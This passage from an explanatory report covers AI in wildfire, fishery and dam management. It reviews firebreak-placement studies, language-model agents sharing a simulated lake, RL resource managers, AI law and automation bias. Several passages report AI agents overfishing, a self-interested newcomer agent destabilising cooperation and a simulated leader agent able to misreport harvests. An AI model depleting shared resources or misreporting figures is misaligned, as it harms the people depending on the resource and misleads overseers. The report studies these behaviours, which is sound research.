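In dry forests such as those of eastern Oregon, frequent mild fires used to burn off undergrowth without killing the thick-barked old pines. When people suppressed these fires, brush and young trees filled the gaps and became fuel for later fires. Because of this history, McGregor and colleagues' simulation began with far more vegetation than the restoration target. Wetter forests near the coast naturally burn much less often, so suppression changed them less.

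The damage from fire suppression is also hard to reverse. If a manager stops suppressing fires after 60 years, mild fires don't return at once, because the next fire burns through 60 years of growth. Crews may first have to thin the trees or light controlled fires in damp weather. An algorithm trained on records from the suppression era would have many examples of quick success and few of landscapes where managers let mild fires burn.

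### Where to put firebreaks

Firebreaks are strips or patches where crews remove vegetation to stop a fire from spreading. In *Advancing Forest Fire Prevention*, Murray, Castillo and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks with reinforcement learning (RL) to place them. They used two real landscapes in Alberta, divided into one-hectare cells. The network chose one cell at a time until it had cleared 5 percent of the landscape. A simulator then started fires, and the reward depended only on how many cells burned.

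They compared the networks with random placement and with a hand-written heuristic that clears the cells from which fire would spread to the most other cells. The table gives the average share of the landscape that burned.

| Placement | 400 hectares | 1,600 hectares |
|---|---|---|
| No firebreaks | about 18% | about 31% |
| Random | 16.1% | 28.4% |
| Heuristic | 12.9% | 23.3% |
| Best network | 11.3% | 21.6% |

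The networks failed to learn good placements unless they first imitated examples of the heuristic's choices. Murray and colleagues tried 15 combinations of network and training method on the smaller landscape, and the weakest did about as well as the heuristic. But the heuristic is much faster and can handle far larger areas, which matters because the Deschutes simulation had about a million squares and the study's larger landscape had 1,600.

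On the smaller landscape, the best network's firebreaks saved about 27 hectares per fire compared with no firebreaks, but crews would have to keep 20 hectares clear permanently. If a fire comes once in 50 years, that is a poor trade for the forest itself. It could be an excellent one if the firebreaks protect a village, but the reward gave every cell equal weight, whether it contained a village or a bog. It also treated every burned cell as a loss, even where a mild fire would benefit the forest.

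All the simulated fires started near the centre of the landscape, so a network can do well by enclosing the centre but may do badly if a fire arrives from outside. Murray and colleagues mapped which parts of the landscape influenced the networks' choices. Some of these maps suggested that earlier firebreaks influenced a network's choices, while another highlighted areas with no obvious connection to the choice. It is easy, though, to forbid a network to clear particular cells, so a community could protect a burial ground or a spawning stream before training begins.

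### AI on current fires

Agencies mostly use AI to give information to the people fighting fires. The US Forest Service's *Leveraging AI to Support Wildfire Response with Research and Innovation* (2026) describes work with Microsoft, Google and the Defense Department on freely available tools for use before, during and after fires. In Falconer's *How AI is playing a growing role in wildfire response* (2026), a US wildfire official says AI can help "separate noise from reality". According to Hossain's *Drones Are Already on the Front Lines of Wildfire Response* (2026), federal agencies already fly drones to map fires, find hotspots and ignite controlled burns, while researchers are still testing AI forecasts of fire and smoke.

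Nichols (2026) reports in *Mila, federal researchers develop AI tool to better predict wildfire behaviour* that Canadian federal researchers and the AI institute Mila have built a model that estimates the area a fire could burn, and does so faster than the country's existing tools. Speed is more useful in wildfire decisions than in planning a dam release, because a change of wind can make a fire map obsolete within the hour.

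US Forest Service researchers and fire managers in Washington State have studied where a fireline, a cleared strip that crews defend, is likely to hold. The agency's *Seven days ahead* (2026) explains that the odds can change substantially with wind, humidity and vegetation, so a line that looks safe on Monday may be dangerous for a crew on Thursday. Managers can check a forecast map within days by recording which lines held, and one busy summer could provide hundreds of cases. They would need to include the lines that crews abandoned because the map rated them poorly, since the record would otherwise show only how the map performed where people trusted it.

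## Experiments in which AI agents share or allocate a common resource

A dam operator can carry out a decision alone, but a fishery or a pasture usually has many users, and each decides how much to take. Whatever one user takes is no longer available to the others, and it is hard to stop anyone from taking more. Economists call a resource like this a common-pool resource.

Suppose five boats share a lake that holds at most 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever they leave doubles by the next month. If each boat takes 10 tonnes, 50 remain and the lake refills. If one boat takes 20, the remaining 40 grow to only 80. The boats must then catch 30 tonnes in total, instead of 50, for the lake to refill. If they share that cut equally, each boat loses 4 tonnes, but the boat that took 20 has already gained 10. Every crew has the same incentive to take more, and if all five boats take 20 tonnes, the lake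 is empty within a month.

Simple models of self-interest predict that people who share a resource will deplete it, an outcome known as the "tragedy of the commons". *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Leibo and colleagues, 2017) points out that real societies sometimes find stable ways to cooperate instead. Researchers have since tested whether AI systems can do the same, both as users who share a resource and as managers who divide it among people.

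### Language models as fishers

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built a simulation called GovSim around a lake like the one in the example. Five copies of one language model each choose a catch in private. They then see what the others took and discuss it before the next month. If $h_t$ is the stock at the start of month $t$ and $H_t$ is the total catch, the stock regrows by the rule

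$$h_{t+1} = \min\bigl(100,\; 2\,(h_t - H_t)\bigr).$$

If the stock falls below 5 tonnes, the fishery collapses permanently. A run counts as surviving if it lasts 12 months. Two other versions, about sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, use the same equation. The table combines all three versions, with five runs of each.

| Model | Runs that survived | Average months survived |
|---|---|---|
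| GPT-4o | 53% | 9.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 47% | 6.9 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 40% | 6.6 |
| Qwen-110B | 20% | 4.5 |
| GPT-4 | 7% | 3.9 |
| Eight others | 0% | 1.0 to 1.8 |

When Piatti and colleagues stopped the four best models from communicating, overuse of the resource rose by 22 percent. The agreements that agents reached by communicating were fragile, however. When the researchers added a newcomer after three months with instructions to maximise its own profit, GPT-4o's survival rate fell from 53 to 33 percent.

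They also used a prompt based on the moral test "What if everybody does that?" to tell each agent that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. Average survival rose by four months. Silverio and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, found that the gain came mainly from the number in the prompt rather than the moral principle. The number in effect gave the agents a perfect stock assessment, which no real fishery has.

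### Newer models and harder lakes

Newer models have done better than those in the table. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the fishery version in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*. DeepSeek-V3, a newer model, lasted all 12 months in every run, as did GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o. Silverio and colleagues found that even a fairly small recent model could sustain the resource. *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* (van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained to reason step by step outperform general models of similar size.

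Survival alone does not show that a group managed the lake well, however, because a group that never fished would also survive. In the repeat, GPT-4o lasted the year but caught only 59 percent of what the lake could have supplied.

Wording also affected the results more than it should have. Curvo and colleagues replaced the lake with a mathematically equivalent scenario in which agents had to clear rubbish from a shared house. Several models that had emptied the lake within two months lasted the full year in the house. Agents in the house sometimes discussed taking turns, which they never did when fishing. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) removed communication from GovSim and compared two sets of reasoning instructions. Agents that worked out a division of labour from the shared situation caught 400 in total, compared with 207 for agents that tried to predict one another.

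Curvo and colleagues also tested groups that mixed stronger and weaker models, much as real fisheries mix careful and careless users. Four DeepSeek-V3 agents sustained the lake's fish stock alongside one GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model that overfished at first but cut back after they talked to it. With two GPT-4o-minis, only one run in three lasted the year, and with three, the fish stock collapsed in the first month. The stronger agents could not talk to the others until after the first harvest, which could be too late to prevent a collapse.

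In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) gave eight more recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, a harder task. Each of five agents needed 7 units of fish a round and dropped out permanently if its catch and savings fell short of that. In some runs, the agents could also write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. The table shows how often, out of 40 runs in each case, a group reached the twelfth round without any agent dropping out.

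| Lake | No laws | Agents make laws |
|---|---|---|
| Steady, can supply 50 units a round | 52.5% | 75% |
| Declines until it can supply 32.5 | 5% | 5% |
| Declines until it can supply 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

The first row gives the most reason to worry that newer models haven't solved the problem. The lake could supply 50 units and the agents needed only 35, yet without laws nearly half the groups lost an agent or ran out of fish. Laws seemed to help, but the difference could still be due to chance after Rehm corrected for the number of comparisons. Many of the models were small and cheap, and stronger models may do better.

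The declining lakes resemble a sea that is becoming less productive. In the second row, all the agents could survive only if they saved enough of the early surplus to cover the later shortage exactly. In the third, the lake could eventually feed four agents but not five, so the group needed savings from elsewhere or fewer members.

Rehm tried three remedies for that last case. Letting one agent pass laws without a vote raised the success rate only to 15 percent, a gain that could be chance. A starting reserve of 100 units raised it to 27.5 percent, or 11 of 40 runs, and ten of those 11 groups kept all five members. Letting the models reason at greater length before acting also raised it to 27.5 percent, but all 11 successful groups expelled someone. The score counted both outcomes as survival without starvation, but a fishing community would see a large difference between the equivalent remedies,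 a relief fund and a reduction in the number of boats.

Agents often drafted laws to expel members but rarely passed them. In a separate test, Rehm repeatedly put versions of one such law to a vote. It passed 8 percent of the time when a preview named who would be removed immediately, and 55 percent when the removal would happen in a later round. Most voters mentioned the removal in their reasons even when it was deferred, so they had not simply missed it. A manager who asks a language model whether to retire part of a fleet should ask the question in several ways and check whether the answer changes.

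Random regrowth makes the lake harder to manage as well. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the remaining stock each cycle by a random number between 1 and 3. The average multiplier is still 2, but taking half the stock of a full lake is no longer safe. The 50 tonnes left grow to between 50 and 100 tonnes in the worse half of cases and to 100, the most the lake can hold, in the better half. The stock recovers to only 87.5 tonnes on average, so good cycles do not make up for bad ones. Electing a leader with a published plan raised survival time by 129 percent and the total harvest by 55 percent.

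### A trained manager for human players

In all of these simulations, the agents take the resource for themselves. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) instead trained a neural network to manage a pool for people. The 4,952 participants, from Britain and the United States, played online in groups of four for real money.

The pool starts at its maximum of 200 units. Each round, the manager divides some or all of it among the players, who decide how much to give back. Whatever they return grows by 40 percent, so the pool stays full if the manager hands out everything and players return about 71 percent of it. If the manager gives each player 50 units, each can keep about 14 per round indefinitely. A player who keeps all 50 gains almost 36 extra that round, while the pool drops to 150 and everyone's next share falls by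 12.5.

Koster and colleagues compared the network with three simple managers. All three used the formula

$$e_i = w\,\frac{R}{4} + (1-w)\,R\,\frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j},$$

where $R$ is the pool, $e_i$ is what player $i$ receives and $c_i$ is what that player returned in the previous round. An equal manager has $w = 1$. A proportional manager has $w = 0$, so a player who returns nothing gets nothing ever again. A mixed manager has $w = 0.5$.

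Training the network required more play than people could provide, so Koster and colleagues trained other networks to imitate how several hundred groups had played. They used reinforcement learning (RL) to find the manager that earned these virtual players the most, then tested it on real people. In the first experiment, 640 participants formed 160 groups, 40 for each manager, and played 40 rounds. The Gini coefficient measures inequality and is 0 when everyone earns the same.

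| Manager | Pool lasted with at least one player | Pool lasted with all four | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 5% | about 0.1 |
| Mixed | 30% | 30% | about 0.1 |
| Proportional | 60% | 0% | just under 0.4 |
| Trained network | 65% | 36% or 55% | just over 0.2 |

The last row is uncertain because the paper gives 55 percent "of these", meaning of the games that lasted. There were 26 such games, and 55 percent of 26 is not a whole number. Since 55 percent of all 40 games is exactly 22, the higher figure may be the intended one. Players earned about 150 percent more under the network than under the proportional manager, the best of the other three. Earnings under the equal and mixed managers were evenly spread mainly because nobody earned much.

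The network shared more equally when the pool was large. When a player kept too much, the network typically withheld funds from that player for one to five rounds, then made a generous offer to bring them back. The proportional manager shut such players out permanently, so the pool often lasted with only one or two players still using it.

Koster and colleagues turned these observations into a rule that keeps the formula above but sets

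$$w = \left(\frac{R}{200}\right)^{22}.$$

The exponent makes the rule almost entirely proportional until the pool is nearly full. A player who returned nothing in the last round receives 50 units if the pool is at 200, about 15 at 190, about 4 at 180 and almost nothing at 150. Once the others rebuild the pool, the player gets another chance.

In a second experiment, the simple rule earned players about as much as the network and shared the money more equally. A retrained network later earned players more than the rule did, but again shared the money less equally. Players preferred the rule, which they found fairer and easier to understand. The comparison somewhat favored the rule, because the instructions explained how the rule worked but described only the network's goal. Still, a fishery could probably adopt a one-line rule more easily than a network, and here using the rule reduced earnings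 little or not at all.

### From the game to a fishery

The AI manager in Koster and colleagues' experiment decides how much each player gets, but it cannot stop players from keeping all of it. A fisheries agency can cap the total catch by law, so it has less need to encourage restraint. The experiment is more relevant to dividing a quota, which the southern bluefin tuna formula leaves to negotiation, than to setting one. Neither the experiment nor GovSim, where each agent controls only its own catch, provides much evidence on whether a language model could set a quota.

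Both games also supply an exact count of the resource, and the simple rule depends heavily on it. In the older stock assessments that Edgar and colleagues checked, the average error was 11.5 percent of the maximum. If the count were too high by that much, a pool of 177 units would appear to be a full pool of 200. With 177 units, the rule should give equal sharing a weight of only about 7 percent, but it would instead divide everything equally and allocate 23 units that did not exist. A lower exponent would make the rule less sensitive to such errors, though Koster and colleagues' simulations favoured a high one.

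The pool in the game shrinks only because players keep too much. A fish stock can also shrink after a poor breeding year, when nobody has behaved badly, and the rule would still give the least to whoever had left the fewest fish in the water. Those fishers may be the poorest, who can least afford to leave fish behind. A boat owner could go bankrupt after five seasons without a quota, a far greater loss than the little money a player loses over five rounds of the game.

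The software in both games records every catch or contribution correctly. In a real fishery, a rule that rewards fishers for leaving fish uncaught also rewards them for overstating how much they left. Suppose four fishers each leave 36 tonnes uncaught, and one of them reports 72. Under the proportional rule, that fisher's share of the next allocation rises from 25 to 40 percent. Some newer simulations add enforcement or deception. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) describes a fishery in which agents can report one another and offenders face bans, but every agent still sees what the others caught. In the elections that Faulkner and colleagues simulated, only the leader sees the true harvest figures and may misreport them. This arrangement is closer to the southern bluefin fishery, where large catches went unreported for years.

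Users also have equal power in both designs. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) points out that every GovSim agent has the same role and right to fish, and proposes a version in which one agent may seize everything left in the pool. In a real fishery, one company might own fifty trawlers while fifty families own one boat each, and the company can lobby for a different rule. Koster and colleagues' players could not talk to one another or put pressure on the manager.

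Collapse also has milder consequences in a game than in a real fishery. Even under the trained network, 35 percent of groups emptied the pool within 40 rounds, but the players lost only part of a bonus. When the northern cod stock collapsed, Canada closed the fishery for 32 years. The network was also trained to maximise average earnings over many games, which can favour a manager that risks collapse. Suppose one manager earns a group 100 units every time, while another earns 150 in 70 percent of games and nothing in the rest. Training would choose the second because it averages 105, but a fishing town that depends on a single stock would face a 30 percent chance of losing it.

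## Legal responsibility and human review

Nobody was held responsible when the shared pool ran out in those experiments, but a public agency that sets a quota or opens a dam's gates can be taken to court. New AI laws are adding to agencies' duties, though unevenly, and most of them rely on a person to catch an AI system's mistakes.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists eight areas in which a system can count as high-risk. One is critical infrastructure, which includes AI used as a "safety component" in the supply of water. A safety component is, roughly, a part that protects people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. The Act's preamble gives systems that monitor water pressure as an example.

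Software that warns operators when a city's reservoir is about to overtop its dam would probably qualify as a safety component. A program that plans every release is a harder case, because the preamble describes safety components as parts that the infrastructure does not need in order to function. A company could argue that a program running the gates is part of normal operation. Regulators may well reject that reading, which would exempt the program that can do the most damage, but the wording leaves room for the dispute.

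The other seven areas are biometrics, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democracy. Fishing quotas and felling plans fit none of them. A learned rule that set the catch for a whole sea would therefore not be subject to the high-risk duties that apply to an alarm on a water main. A driverless logging machine might come under separate rules for AI in regulated products, but those cover the machine's safety, not which trees it cuts.

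Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check that their data are suitable and design the systems so that people can oversee them. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, override it and stop it. Organisations that use the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

None of this applies yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amendment moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties did not change, according to Mills's *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026). The delay was partly due to late technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide its researchers updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard by October 2026.

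### American fisheries law

The Magnuson-Stevens Act, the main US fisheries law, has no special rules for AI, but it limits what a council could delegate. NOAA Fisheries' *National Standard 2* quotes the Act's requirement that management measures "be based upon the best scientific information available". The word "available" means managers cannot wait for certainty. If a neural network estimated a stock better than the existing assessment, a council would have a legal reason to use it. Federal guidelines also list transparency and verification as criteria for good information, which would favour a network that outsiders can test. The Federal Register (2013) notes that these guidelines do not have the force of law.

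Regional councils propose catch limits, such as the one for Alaskan pollock. Each council has a scientific and statistical committee, whose role Congress strengthened in 2007. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a council's annual catch limits may not exceed the fishing levels that its scientific committee or peer review process recommends. A council could use a rule learned by an AI system to choose a quota only up to that ceiling.

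This arrangement is a stronger safeguard than asking one official to approve a recommendation, because the scientific committee sets the catch limit separately and the council must stay within it. The protection would mostly disappear if the committee and the council relied on the same model, because an overestimate of the stock would raise both the limit and the proposed quota.

### Federal rules for "high-impact" AI

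American agencies also have to follow *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo from OMB, the White House budget office. Under the memo, AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. OMB presumes that AI used for safety-critical functions of critical infrastructure is high-impact. It does not presume the same for AI used to set fishing quotas or timber plans, but an agency could still decide that such a use meets the definition.

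For a high-impact system, an agency must:

- test it before use and assess its likely effects, with a review by someone who did not help develop it
- monitor it and train the people who operate it
- provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe
- offer appeals and a way for the public to comment.

An official must sign to accept the risk. Agencies had a year, until April 2026, to document these practices, and must stop using any system that does not comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", but the agency must normally publish a summary of the waiver. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) also requires agencies to report each high-impact use individually.

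The memo does not cover systems that follow only rules written by people. The table shows how the memo and the EU's list would probably apply to some of the systems in earlier sections.

| System | EU AI Act | US federal AI rules |
|---|---|---|
| Learned model that warns of a dam overtopping | Probably high-risk from December 2027 | Presumed high-impact if it is a principal basis for the agency's decision |
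| Quota rule learned by a neural network | Not on the high-risk list | Depends on the agency's reading |
| Quota formula written by people, as for southern bluefin tuna | Not AI | Not AI |
| Timber company's screen for choosing trees on its own land | Not on the high-risk list | Does not apply |

Whether a system falls in the category depends largely on how agencies read the words "principal basis". OMB presumes that AI used to screen job applicants is included, but FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that the government's personnel agency thinks AI that supports the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside the category. A dam agency could similarly argue that its software only informs the operator.

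Appeals are also better suited to correcting quotas that are too small than quotas that are too large. A skipper whose quota is too small knows at once and has a reason to complain, but the people who lose most from a quota that is too large may not start fishing for another ten years.

### The flood below Wivenhoe Dam

Courts have already examined in detail how the operators of Wivenhoe Dam, upstream of Brisbane in Australia, used forecasts. The dam belongs to Seqwater, a government-owned water company, and it stores drinking water and holds back floods. In January 2011, four flood engineers were running it under a manual they had drafted.

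The manual told the engineers to predict how high the lake would rise and choose a strategy to match. The priority at lower levels was to keep rural bridges open. At higher levels it became protecting the city, and finally saving the dam. The predictions had to use the "best forecast rainfall" as well as measurements of rain that had already fallen.

Those forecasts were rough. The weather bureau gave a range for the next 24 hours, such as 30 to 50 millimetres, and published four-day and eight-day maps with forecast points 50 kilometres apart. It gave no probabilities. About half of the river's catchment lies below the dam, so the location of the rain mattered as much as the amount. Rain above the dam fills the lake and is a reason to release water early, while rain below it fills the river and is a reason to wait.

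Extreme rain fell from 9 to 11 January. The lake rose so high that the engineers had to release large amounts of water to protect the dam while the river was already swollen. The releases made up 39 to 51 percent of the peak flow at a gauge just above the city, according to the summary of the NSW Supreme Court's judgment in *Rodriguez & Sons Pty Ltd v Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority* (2019). The owner of a flooded sports shop sued on behalf of more than 6,000 people and businesses. The case was heard in the neighbouring state of New South Wales but decided under Queensland law.

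The trial judge found that the engineers had been negligent in failing to use forecasts as the manual required, and called this a systemic failure rather than a mistake "made in the heat of the moment". The court held their employers liable for this negligence, assigning half of the liability to Seqwater, 30 percent to another water company, SunWater, and 20 percent to the state of Queensland.

SunWater and the state settled, but Seqwater appealed and won. In *Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority t/as Seqwater v Rodriguez & Sons* (2021), the NSW Court of Appeal agreed with the trial judge that the manual required the engineers to use forecasts, but disagreed about how they should calculate the lake's future level. The trial judge had read the manual as telling them to assume that no water would leave the lake.

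The appeal judges used an example to show the effect of ignoring outflow. If 500 cubic metres of water a second flow into the lake for four days and the same amount flows out, the level does not change. Engineers who ignored the outflow would overestimate the lake's volume by about 172 million cubic metres and switch to the strategy for protecting the city, although nothing threatened it. All the simulations of what competent engineers would have done assumed that they would ignore the outflow, and without that assumption most of the findings of negligence failed.

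The appeal court also applied the lower standard of care that Queensland law sets for public authorities. Seqwater would be liable only if its conduct was so unreasonable that no public authority could properly have thought it reasonable. InDaily Queensland's *Dam devastation* (2022) reports that Australia's highest court refused to hear a further appeal in April 2022. The settlement with the other two defendants still stands, according to *Wivenhoe Dam*, a page by the litigation funder Omni Bridgeway. The flood victims could therefore recover money for half of the liability, but nothing from Seqwater, the dam's owner.

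The trial judgment ran to more than 1,500 pages and the appeal hearing took ten days, even though the engineers had worked from a written manual and could explain how they read it. Software for managing releases would need a similar assumption about future outflow. An expert witness could find the line of code that contains this assumption in a conventional program, but a neural network trained on past releases might have no such line. The expert would then have to infer the assumption by running the network on hypothetical storms.

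### If an operator follows or overrules the software

Neither court considered AI, but their reasoning suggests who would be liable for its advice. The trial court held the employers responsible for their engineers. By the same principle, a dam's owner would be responsible for an operator who approved a bad recommendation from a program, which cannot pay damages itself. The owner might then try to recover the money from the developer, who would argue that a person had made the final decision.

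An operator who followed the software would have a fairly good defence in Queensland. Seqwater's engineers had followed the strategy of a senior engineer who worked for SunWater, and the appeal court counted this in Seqwater's favour. If the manual had told them to use a program, they could have made a similar argument. But the senior engineer was a qualified person whom they could question, so a court might be less forgiving of someone who simply accepted a program's output.

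Overruling the software would not automatically be negligent either. The appeal court held that departing from the manual did not by itself breach the lower standard. Under an ordinary standard of reasonable care, the operator would be at greater risk of liability, because a rejected recommendation that turned out to be right would be strong evidence against them.

Operators have a reason to agree with the software even when they doubt it, because they may take the blame alone if they reject good advice but share it with the people who chose and built the system if they follow bad advice. An agency could reduce this pressure by asking operators for a short written reason for every major water release, whether or not the release follows the software's recommendation.

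Fisheries rarely produce a lawsuit like the one over Wivenhoe Dam. People can challenge an American fishing quota in court, but a judge who finds it unlawful will usually send it back to the agency rather than compensate anyone for a depleted stock. A collapse also tends to follow many years of quotas, so it is hard to attribute to one decision or one piece of advice.

### How often people accept wrong advice

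Having a person approve each decision helps only if that person notices when the system is wrong. Automation bias includes both accepting the system's wrong advice and missing problems it did not flag. Recent experiments have mostly studied how people respond to wrong advice.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then judged the images again at least two weeks later with an AI estimate beside each one. They did better overall with the AI, but they replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one at a rate of about 7 percent. The AI's figure influenced their final answer almost as much as their own first estimate did. Limiting their time, as the study did in half of the cases, did not make them accept wrong advice more often, but it made the resulting errors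 larger.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants identified a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were better than the public at judging when to trust the algorithm. Their training may explain the difference, but so may self-selection, because the cadets volunteered for the survey and fewer than half of those invited completed it.

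Rejecting correct advice can be as harmful as accepting wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew overrode it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when correcting it took extra work or when they had a favourable view of AI.

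These results may not carry over to dams or fisheries, since none of these studies ran a comparable experiment in either setting. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence was weaker when specialists did realistic versions of their own work. Many of the stronger results came from online workers who were paid by the task and had little reason to check carefully. Dam operators have strong reasons to check, but they may have less time to do so.

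### When a second opinion reduces mistakes

A reviewer can also add mistakes by rejecting good advice. Suppose the system is wrong in a share $e$ of its recommendations. The reviewer rejects a share $d$ of the wrong ones and a share $f$ of the right ones, and every rejection reverses the outcome. The review reduces the number of mistakes only if

$$e\,d > (1-e)\,f.$$

If the system is wrong 5 percent of the time, human review reduces the number of mistakes only if the reviewer is more than 19 times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a right one. A reviewer who rejects 60 percent of wrong recommendations and 5 percent of right ones would raise the number of mistakes per thousand decisions from 50 to about 68.

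That reviewer may still be worth having. If accepting a wrong recommendation does nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the reviewer needs to be only a little over twice as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a right one, and easily meets that standard. Review is therefore most useful where the system's mistakes are much worse than the reviewer's, as when a missed flood is far worse than some wasted water.

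The required ratio rises as the system improves. At an error rate of 1 percent, it is 99 to 1, before allowing for the size of the harm. People also check less carefully when a machine is nearly always right, so a dam operator who has seen five years of good recommendations is badly prepared for the first dangerous one. A review quoted by Kahn and colleagues found significantly more automation bias when the automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

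### Time, data, authority and skill

The experiments with pathologists and label-checkers suggest that reviewers miss worse errors when their work is hurried or laborious. Hourly reviews, like those during the typhoon in Ningbo, give people more time than recommendations that change every five minutes. A fishery committee has months and is more likely to lack evidence than time. When a forest is thinned, a machine may choose hundreds of trees in a shift, too many for anyone to approve one by one. If 10 percent of the machine's choices are bad, a forester who checks 50 at random before felling has a 99 percent chance of finding at least one bad choice, but the chance falls to about 40 percent if only 1 percent are bad.

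A reviewer who sees only the system's inputs and its answer will tend to repeat its errors. For example, an official approving a catch quota of 20 percent of the estimated fish stock can confirm the multiplication and still miss that the estimate is far too high. Data the model does not use, such as a separate survey or gauge reading, gives the reviewer something to compare with the system's figures. According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), people rely on AI less blindly if they must decide before they see its recommendation. An operator could write down a planned water release, and a scientific committee a range for the quota, before opening the model's output. The same research suggests that an AI's explanations help when checking the answer is easier than doing the task alone, but can otherwise increase misplaced trust.

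*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that oversight depends first on organisational design and then on screen design. An operator who needs three signatures to reject a recommendation but none to accept one will accept most recommendations. The reviewer should be able to stop an action at once and explain afterwards. Refusals also need limits, or officials could discard any quota that the industry dislikes. The exceptional-circumstances provisions for southern bluefin tuna limit refusals by stating in advance when members may depart from the quota formula.

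*Retained skill.* Pathologists relied less on the AI if they were more experienced or more confident in their own unaided estimates. This does not prove that experience protected them, and the study did not follow them long enough to show whether skill fades with use of the system. *Trusting the Tool* cites a worrying finding from office work that people with fluent AI help felt they understood a great deal but learned the least. Agencies can guard against this by having staff make some decisions without the system, and by putting known errors into training exercises to measure how many reviewers catch. Both measures need experienced staff, and the US Forest Service has fewer to spare after losing about a fifth of its workforce in 2025.
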